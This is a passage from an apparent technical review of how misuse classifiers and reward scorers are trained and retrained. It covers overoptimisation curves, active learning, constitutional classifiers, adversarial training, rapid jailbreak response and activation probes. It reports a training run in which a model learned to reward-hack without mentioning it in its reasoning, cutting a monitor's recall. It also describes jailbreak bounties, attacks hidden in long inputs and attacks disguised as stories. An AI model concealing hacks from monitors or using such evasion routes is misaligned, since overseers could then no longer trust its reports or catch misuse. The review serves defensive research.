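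To measure how far the answers had moved from the original generator's, they used the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. For best-of-*n* it has an exact formula:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The output filter of Welbl and colleagues chose among at most four continuations, so its divergence was at most 0.64 nats. For a filter that retries until a reply passes, the divergence is log(1/*s*), where *s* is the share of replies that pass. The jailbreak prompt in the earlier example had a pass rate of 14.4%, which gives 1.9 nats.

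In both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the original generator's score set to zero, these curves fitted the results well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α measures how much early optimisation helps, and β measures how quickly the benefit declines. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL divergence.

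As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 was a prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score there.

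The proxy's own score kept rising while the gold score fell. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score dropped. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Generator size mattered surprisingly little. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

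Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, because some of its changes to the text don't affect the score. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimization pressure under the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence.

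### Why a scorer fails on the text it selects

Gao and colleagues give two main explanations for the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The first is noise. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves. An answer with a high proxy score is then probably both better than average and lucky. Its expected quality above the average is its proxy score above the average, multiplied by

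variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point better than the mean. The proxy therefore overstates their quality, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality. This kind of noise can't explain why the gold score falls.

The second explanation is distribution shift. The proxy was trained on the original generator's answers, and optimisation moves the text away from them. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. That rule fails once the generator writes answers longer than any in the training data and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect failures like this to be the main reason for the fall.

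Optimisation also differs from an ordinary change of generator because it selects for the scorer's mistakes, so an error rate measured on random text does not predict the error rate on text chosen by the scorer. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that earns it the highest possible proxy score. Such answers would barely affect the error rate on a held-out test of random answers. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of returning a bad one, because that is the chance that at least one of them has the feature.

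The same reasoning should apply to a misuse classifier if a developer trains a generator to get lower harm scores from it, or returns the lowest-scoring of many replies. The curves may not carry over, however. Gao and colleagues measured average quality, whereas a misuse classifier has to find rare harmful replies, and one bad mistake can matter more than a small drop in the average. Also, their gold scorer was a language model with the same architecture as the proxies, and its labels contained no random errors. Human labels are noisier and can differ systematically from what people want, a difference this experiment doesn't measure.

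### Retraining the scorer on fresh text

The natural remedy is to collect new labels on the optimised generator's answers and retrain the scorer, much as DAgger collects labels on the states its learner visits. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose that the generator covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new scorer for each. Each round adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), so the total is

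gold score = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, a third round adds 0.41β*d* and a fourth adds 0.29β*d*. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Retraining doesn't reduce the losses from noise, which are part of α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of retraining over four rounds. They used a generator with 410 million parameters, proxy scorers with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions and the gold scorer labelled the resulting pairs. A new proxy was then trained on those labels, and the generator was optimised against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

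When the generator was trained against the first proxy, its gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and became negative. When the generator restarted from its original version each round, its gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank with each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, which roughly fits the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

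Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to build each new training set. Keeping all the data from earlier rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all the rounds did slightly better than the newest data alone. Keeping everything also gave the last scorer four times as many labels as the first, so the advantage may come from the quantity of data as well as its variety.

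The version that used only the newest data is a better test of on-policy text because its first and fourth scorers were trained on the same number of instructions. The generator also started from the same weights each time, so the main difference was which generator had written the answers. The fourth scorer still prevented the collapse, so fresh text helped even without extra labels. This is closer to a direct comparison of on-policy and off-policy data than most of the work on misuse classifiers, although it used four random seeds, one small generator and a scorer of general quality rather than misuse.

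Averaging the scores or weights of all the proxies so far did about as well as using the latest proxy alone, which made it a poor substitute for keeping old data. With the larger proxies, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from keeping all the data.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a better scorer didn't always correct a generator that had already learned to exploit an earlier one. When each round continued from the last generator instead of restarting, the generator overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round from a mix of old and new weights worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover. These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' formula, which also describes a generator that continues from round toround. The formula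 assumes that the scorer changes after each short stretch of optimisation, whereas Wolf and colleagues' rounds were long enough for the generator to overoptimise before the scorer changed. Companies that train a generator against a misuse classifier may be safer retraining the classifier early than waiting until the scores look suspicious.

The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that the process is a case of performative prediction, and that the convergence theorem's sensitivity condition generally fails here because reinforcement learning can turn a small change in the scorer into a large change in the generator.

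It is also hard to predict how many fresh labels a company needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect. Wolf and colleagues used a gold scorer that could easily label as much text as they wanted, which human reviewers looking for rare harm can't do.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

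Retraining on fresh text works only if the text still contains evidence of what the scorer is meant to detect. A training accident at Google shows how that evidence can disappear. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require.

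Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

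Suppose that the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks, and that a monitor catches every hack the reasoning mentions and no others. For every 100 hacks at the start, the numbers would be:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning and caught | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned and missed | 11 | 46 |
| Monitor's recall | 89% | 64% |

The monitor's flags fell by about 10% while hacking rose by 26%. An operator who assumed that recall had stayed the same would conclude that the model was hacking less. Counting hacking-related words would be even more misleading, because those fell by 61%. The word count may have fallen further than the flags because the model still mentioned many of its hacks but used fewer of the telltale words.

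Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the scoring. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to write about hacking less. The quoted passage has no matching figures for the amount of hacking in the second run, so the 26% rise may have another cause. Models can learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning even without a penalty on their reasoning. Each condition had only one small run, so the exact percentages could also be quite different in another model.

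Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The monitor was for cheating rather than misuse, but the lesson is relevant to any classifier that reads reasoning traces. If the reasoning before a silent hack looks the same as the reasoning before an honest solution, a classifier can't tell the two apart without also reading the solution, however many fresh, correctly labelled examples it learns from.

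An output classifier for misuse has an advantage because a harmful reply has to contain something the user can act on. Training against the classifier can change how the reply looks, but it can't easily remove all evidence of harm while leaving the reply useful, so the classifier can still learn from fresh labelled replies.

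## Ways of collecting training data for rare harmful outputs

The most direct way to get on-policy training data is to label random exchanges from the live product, but this is far too slow when harm is rare. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers have to label about 10 million to find 1,000 harmful ones. If 20% of exchanges within some range of an existing classifier's scores are harmful, reviewers can find 1,000 by labeling about 5,000 from that range.

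That takes 2,000 times fewer labels, but reviewers never see a kind of harm that the old classifier scores low, so their labels can't teach the new classifier to detect it. All the cheaper methods have some version of this problem, because a classifier, a written policy or a paid attacker determines which harmful text is collected.

### Estimating what a selective sample leaves out

As with random review of passed replies, weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimates unbiased. Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and reviews three score bands at different rates:

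| Score band | Exchanges | Harmful | Share reviewed | Labels | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 80 | 100% | 400 | 1 |
| Middle | 9,600 | 15 | 25% | 2,400 | 4 |
| Low | 990,000 | 5 | 0.3% | 2,970 | 333 |

In the middle band, reviewers find 3.75 harmful exchanges on average, and counting each as four gives the correct total of 15. The estimate for the low band is also correct on average, but a single audit provides little information. In about 66 out of 67 audits, reviewers find nothing and the estimate is zero. In the remaining one, they usually find one harmful exchange and the estimate is 333.

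An audit that finds no harmful exchanges still sets an upper limit on how many the classifier missed. If a share *p* of the passed exchanges is harmful, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. Finding none in 3,000 is therefore compatible with up to about 1,000 misses per million. This service has only 100 harmful exchanges per million, so the audit can't distinguish a classifier that catches nearly all of them from one that catches none. Lowering the limit to 10 misses per million would require labeling about 300,000 exchanges and finding no harmful ones.

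Small audits of passed text are still worthwhile because they detect large failures. If a new jailbreak spreads until 1% of passed replies are harmful, labeling 3,000 passed replies will turn up about 30 harmful ones.

Training on a selective sample also makes the classifier overestimate harm in ordinary traffic. Engineers can correct this by using a random sample of that traffic to set the classifier's threshold.

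### Letting the classifier search production traffic

Active learning is the general name for methods in which a model helps choose its own training examples. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI used it to build its moderation classifier. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Engineers draw a large random sample of production traffic and mask personal information.
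2. The latest version of the classifier scores the sample.
3. The system selects some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
4. People label the selected texts, which join the training set, and a new classifier trains on it.

To measure the benefit, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, a trial classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and the system chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. They then repeated the experiment with purely random selection.

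| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |

If these shares come from the roughly 6,000 texts that each method selected, random selection found about two hateful threats and active learning found about 40. With so few random finds, the exact ratio is very uncertain for the rarest categories, but active learning's advantage is clear. The classifiers trained on actively selected text also improved more in every category on about 5,500 production texts.

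This is close to DAgger, except that people label only about 0.4% of what the classifier scores. The repetition also serves a different purpose, because the trial classifiers didn't influence the traffic. Later rounds helped because a better classifier is better at finding harmful text to label. Only the randomly chosen texts can reveal harm that the classifier confidently scores as safe, and a few thousand of them will contain very little of it.

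Markov and colleagues also tested how much production text helps. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The table shows their results on production traffic, averaged over eight categories.

| Training set | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 |
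| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The jump from 0.46 to 0.71 is strong evidence that training on text from the target distribution helps a harm classifier. The last training set is 38% larger than the one before it, but size is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the 69,000 synthetic examples added much less. Labels may explain some of it, because the production labels and the test followed OpenAI's own policy, while the academic datasets among the public examples used other definitions of harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of matching the generator from that of matching the users and their topics.

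Domain-adversarial training uses unlabeled production text. A second network learns to distinguish public text from production text using the classifier's internal features, and the classifier learns features that make this difficult but still detect harm. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this reduces the divergence *d* but does nothing to keep λ small. The method helped a great deal when only public text was labeled, raising the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. Once production labels were available, it raised that score only from 0.62 to 0.63 and slightly lowered the score for hate.

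Active learning needs an initial classifier to search for examples, and the researchers struggled to find public data to train one for self-harm. They had GPT-3 write examples from templates filled with random details, such as the narrator's age and the type of text, and then labelled the results. The classifier got worse when they later added twice as many unreviewed synthetic examples as existing labelled ones, taking each label from the prompt that had produced the text.

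Some superficial features of the public data also correlated with the labels. During internal testing, the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. The researchers wrote synthetic examples to correct such mistakes and adjusted the mix of data sources.

Newer systems use even fewer human labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of research at Google, describes a loop in which a language model first labels a large pool of text. Clustering then finds places where texts with opposite labels look alike, and experts label only those. The summary reports that this cut training data by up to 10,000 times. The method works well for refining the boundary between harmful and harmless text when the language model already has it roughly right. But if the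 model confidently labels a whole kind of harm as safe, those texts are grouped with harmless ones and no expert sees them.

Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Enhancing User Safety*. They built a classifier at Google for search ads that are offensive only alongside a particular query. They took examples both from ads that users had seen and from ads that existing filters had rejected, because using only the ads users had seen would omit everything the filters caught. They then linked ads with similar images and landing pages and spread the "offensive" label along these links to find new candidates, which could include ads whose wording looked innocent.

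People labelled several thousand of these candidates to train a large "teacher" model, which then labelled millions more to train the small model that runs in production. In a live test, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the old one at the same false positive rate. The teacher and the model that judged the results were both Gemini models. The researchers gave them different architectures to reduce shared mistakes, but some probably remain. A chat service could use the same idea by linking conversations that share an account or a prompt template.

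### Writing examples from a policy

Searching traffic doesn't work well for harms that almost never occur, such as serious attempts to make chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead generated examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what is restricted and what is allowed. Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt this first version of the Anthropic system.

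1. A helpful-only model, which has learned to assist with any request, writes requests for every category in the constitution.
2. The model writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals.
4. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the examples, change the system prompts and add known jailbreak styles, often several at once.
5. Engineers add a pool of harmless text and train an input classifier and an output classifier on the result.

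The harmless rules mattered as much as the harmful ones. The constitution for chemical weapons lists permitted chemistry, such as cooking and school experiments, and unrelated topics, such as gardening. It also lists other crimes, because this classifier should ignore them. When the researchers removed the synthetic harmless text and kept only the fixed harmless pool, robustness at a given false positive rate fell sharply. They suggest that the synthetic examples help the classifier learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text. Another possible reason is that, without them, all the synthetic text was harmful, so the classifier could learn to flag text for being synthetic.

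The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

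The researchers then expanded the harmless rules, added more data and retuned the thresholds. The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude did without classifiers, and it raised computing costs by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

These results describe different systems, though they are often quoted together. Bounty programme participants attacked the strict prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.38-point rise comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and was tested with automated attacks. That rise is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it wasn't statistically significant. With the broader constitution, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. It also did better than the prototype on a sample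 of the participants' prompts, but they had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

In a public demo, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's web page on the method (2025). Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the demo did not test a process for repairing them.

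Of the methods here, writing examples from rules handles concept shift best. When the policy changes, engineers edit the constitution and generate a new dataset, whereas they would have to relabel old traffic. The weakness is covariate shift, because the model that writes the examples may not write like real users. In the chemical weapons version, the average false positive rate was low, but the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of easier ones. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

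The basic procedure involves no deployment, so it is very different from DAgger. However, Sharma and colleagues tried a small feedback loop in preliminary experiments. They looked for harmless categories that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false alarms. Like DAgger, this loop uses the classifier's own mistakes, but it corrects only false alarms, not misses.

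### Paying people to find the misses

In adversarial training, researchers search specifically for harmful outputs that the classifier misses. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a filter that would stop a story generator from producing scenes in which characters are injured. They trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets containing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also got past the classifier. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled the results of every round.

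Each new classifier trained on the same total number of snippets, with adversarial examples replacing ordinary ones, so any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on ordinary injurious text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False positive rate on ordinary text | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
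| Time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Attacks took twice as long, but the miss rate on ordinary text didn't measurably change. The test was unlikely to detect a change, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Finding those two misses took a test set of 100,033 snippets, each labelled at least twice. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a classifier this reliable. By contrast, a contractor using the tool could find a miss in the original classifier in 13 minutes.

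Later that year, Redwood Research (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement of the project. After publication, a researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a blatantly violent passage that the final classifier scored as almost certainly safe. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, such as injuries the text only hinted at, so the classifier had learned little about blatant ones.

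Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs that contractors had written the examples. A classifier that learns which generator wrote a reply has the same problem. Redwood proposed retraining far more often. The researchers had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tool, and many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. With frequent retraining, each trick would soon stop working and the contractors would have to find others.

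Frequent retraining would also bring the method closer to DAgger. The two are already similar in that the latest classifier influences which examples people write, people label those examples, and the old data stay in the training set. But the examples come from paid attackers instead of deployment, so DAgger's guarantee about the states a learner will encounter doesn't apply. Adversarial rounds prepare a classifier for deliberate attacks that resemble the ones it has seen, but they don't show what ordinary users write or cover a change in the model that generates the outputs.

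### Expanding a few observed attacks

A service that can't prevent every attack may still stop each one from spreading. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested defences that update after seeing a few successful jailbreaks. They used six published jailbreak strategies against three generators, each protected by the input classifier Llama Guard 2.

For each strategy, the defence was given between one and a handful of successful examples. In a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model summarised how an example worked and wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests, about 1,000 per strategy. The researchers fine-tuned the input classifier on the imitations, the original examples and harmless prompts from WildChat, then set its threshold to keep the old refusal rate.

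Updated with one observed example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which used different encodings or extra instructions, by 93.6%. Four other defences did less well. Text-pattern filters, for instance, were nearly as good on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. Writing more imitations of each example helped a great deal.

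The gains are likely to be smaller in practice. The harmful training prompts were imitations written by a language model, while the harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have kept its refusal rate low partly by learning to recognize WildChat prompts. A harder test would include harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep trying new ones until one got past the updated classifier.

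The method also requires the operator to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume the operator can detect harmful replies after delivery, when there is time for slower checks. Companies do run such checks. For example, an Anthropic document on its safeguards describes real-time classifiers alongside more powerful offline ones that detect jailbreaks afterwards. If both kinds miss an attack, the method has no example of it to expand.

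Like DAgger, rapid response builds new training examples from the system's own failures in use. But it labels only the failures that someone detects, and most of the new text imitates those failures. It works against attackers who adapt, provided that their next attack resembles the last. It does not help with slow changes in ordinary traffic, because they produce no obvious incident.

A related method avoids retraining. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the system retrieves relevant examples and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model classifies an ad. This let Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. Peng and colleagues also used retrieval, giving their classifier the five known attacks most similar to each input. This detected altered attacks better than text patterns did, but fine-tuning worked best.

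### Collecting replies from several generators

An output classifier needs harmful replies, which the methods for obtaining prompts don't provide. The replies collected for WildGuard, one of the guard models compared earlier, came from eight generators (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). These included GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Mistral and three versions of Dolphin, a family of models tuned to refuse very little.

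The researchers sent each prompt to these generators with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 then checked the replies and regrouped any that hadn't followed the instruction. The final dataset had 17,821 prompts, each with one refusal and one compliance. About half of the prompts were adversarial, and many of those were harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

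Because the replies are paired, a classifier can't do well using the prompt alone, and because the data includes harmless jailbreak-style prompts, it can't just flag every prompt in that style. Using several generators also makes it harder to rely on one model's writing style. But the Dolphin models may have written a large share of the harmful replies, so their style could still reveal some labels.

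The labels for whether a reply is harmful are less reliable than the other labels in the set. When people checked 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched theirs 92% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful and 95% on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 82% on whether a reply was harmful. People also disagreed with each other most often on this last question, so part of the problem is that it is hard to answer.

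One step of the process resembles a round of DAgger. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on an early version of the data and found that most of its mistakes involved replies that complied but included warnings or caveats. They then had GPT-4 write 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliances of the difficult kinds. Unlike DAgger, this step used mistakes from a development test and text generated for the purpose. Only about 2% of the final training set is prompts taken directly from real chatbot logs, all without replies.

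Sampling from many generators mainly protects a classifier against a change of generator, and WildGuard's steady results on replies from ten models suggest that it helps. The sample can't include models that don't exist yet, but a company that has just trained a new generator could run the same prompts through it and add the replies to the training data. Those replies would be on-policy in the weak sense.

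Newer guards often train on much more text, but outsiders can learn less about it. The training sets listed by Wu and colleagues range from 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. Qwen3Guard's has 1.19 million, but the list describes them only as in-house, so a company can't tell from the list whether any of them resemble text from its own generator.

A large dataset doesn't prevent shortcuts either. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an output guard built from 478,532 responses organised by a written constitution. The first version had learned to judge the prompt instead of the reply. When tested on matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, it classified both correctly 13.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A guard that looked only at the prompt would never get a pair right, because it would classify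 both replies the same way.

To correct this, Lenin and colleagues trained the guard on another 106,043 replies designed around its mistakes, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. The average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. Part of the search for a decision rule used the same benchmarks, but the score on held-out halves was still 83.3. As in WildGuard, the guard's mistakes determined which examples to add. Because those examples were designed rather than found in live traffic, real replies may still expose mistakes that nobody thought to test.

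## Evidence from classifiers in use at AI companies

Google and Anthropic have each described classifiers they built to screen real users' conversations, including the training data and the distribution shifts that caused problems. Anthropic has also published how often its systems flag production traffic.

### Google's probes and million-token inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a request to find a flaw in code may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix it.

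The Google DeepMind researchers trained the probes on five kinds of text: ordinary short prompts, harmless short prompts about security, short attack requests, and both harmless and malicious conversations of several turns. They set the thresholds using only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The test added four kinds that were missing from training: long harmless inputs, long inputs with an attack inside, published jailbreaks, and stories written to disguise an attack. The kinds used in both training and testing also differed slightly, since the ordinary traffic came from one Google product in training and another in testing, and all the ordinary test prompts were about code.

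The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long inputs by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories, so these inputs may not closely resemble the long inputs that users send. The researchers left long inputs out of the main training set because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much.

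A probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one. The simplest way is to average them, which works badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long input. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −2, and the probe flags any input with an average above zero. A 200-token prompt that is half harmful averages 1 and gets flagged. A 900,000-token input containing the same 100 harmful tokens averages −1.9993 and does not get flagged.

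An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. That helps less than one might expect. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens still carry only 10% of the total weight in the long input, and the score is −1.4. In the test, the averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 88%. (The paper's text blames the attention probe for false alarms on long inputs, but its results show no false alarms there and a great many misses.)

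The first new design, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. Each of several scoring heads picks its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up those scores, so harmless text can't dilute them. But a longer input has more chances to contain a harmless token with a very high score. If one harmless token in ten million triggers a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of causing one, and a 900,000-token input has about a 9% chance. The MultiMax probe in the test missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs, while a version with more heads flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

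The researchers selected a compromise design for further work. It takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. This makes a single stray token less likely to trigger the classifier, while a harmful passage only has to stand out within its own window.

### Results by type of shift

The table gives false positive rates for harmless text and miss rates for attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the last column, is a prompted judge that was not trained on the training set.

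| Test text | In the probes' training? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary, short | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: security questions, short | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: security, several turns | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmless: ordinary, long | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
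| Attacks: short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks: long | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks: published jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks: disguised as stories | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In these results, training on a kind of text is a poor predictor of how well the probe catches it. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, which it had trained on, but only 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, which it hadn't. The jailbreaks are the same requests as the short attacks with extra text around them, and that text seems to have made them easier to catch. The probe may simply react to strange text. Testing it on harmless requests with the same text added would show whether it does.

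An attention probe trained with long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for one trained without them. But the selected probe missed only 3.0% without any long training text, so a better design achieved nearly the same improvement with a fraction of the resources. An automated search that used a language model to write and refine about 2,500 probe designs arrived at similar solutions.

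Better probe designs helped more with some shifts than with others. Disguised attacks still got past the selected probe 42% of the time, only slightly less often than they got past the attention probe. Designing a probe to look for a short suspicious passage doesn't help much when the whole prompt reads like a story.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

The researchers also combined the probe with a prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's score determines the result when it is very low or very high, and all other cases go to Flash. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. The error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Passing on more cases raised the error again. A cheaper setting, which cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, also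 had a lower error than Flash alone.

The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also found the best share by comparing results on the test data, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. If the probe scores an attack as clearly harmless, the attack never reaches the language model, so the combination can't correct the mistake.

The paper concludes that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cites work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. The disguised stories are a mild version of this threat, since a language model wrote each one in a single attempt, without learning whether the classifier had caught it. An earlier version of the attack that used feedback from failed attempts was not significantly more successful, but a patient human attacker might be.

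These results informed Google's later use of probes in production. They come from test sets, some of them synthetic, and do not measure how the deployed probes behave.

### Anthropic's reuse of a model's activations

Anthropic turned to probes for a different reason. It already had classifiers that worked and wanted ones that needed less computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of reusing the guarded model's computation. One was a linear probe. The other was to retrain a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

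Both classifiers were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that human testers had written to attack a different set of classifiers.

The averaging probe did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. Changing only how the probe combined its scores made it perform as well as classifiers that used between 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The new version kept a running score, updated at each token by averaging that token's score equally with the previous running score, and used the highest value the running score reached.

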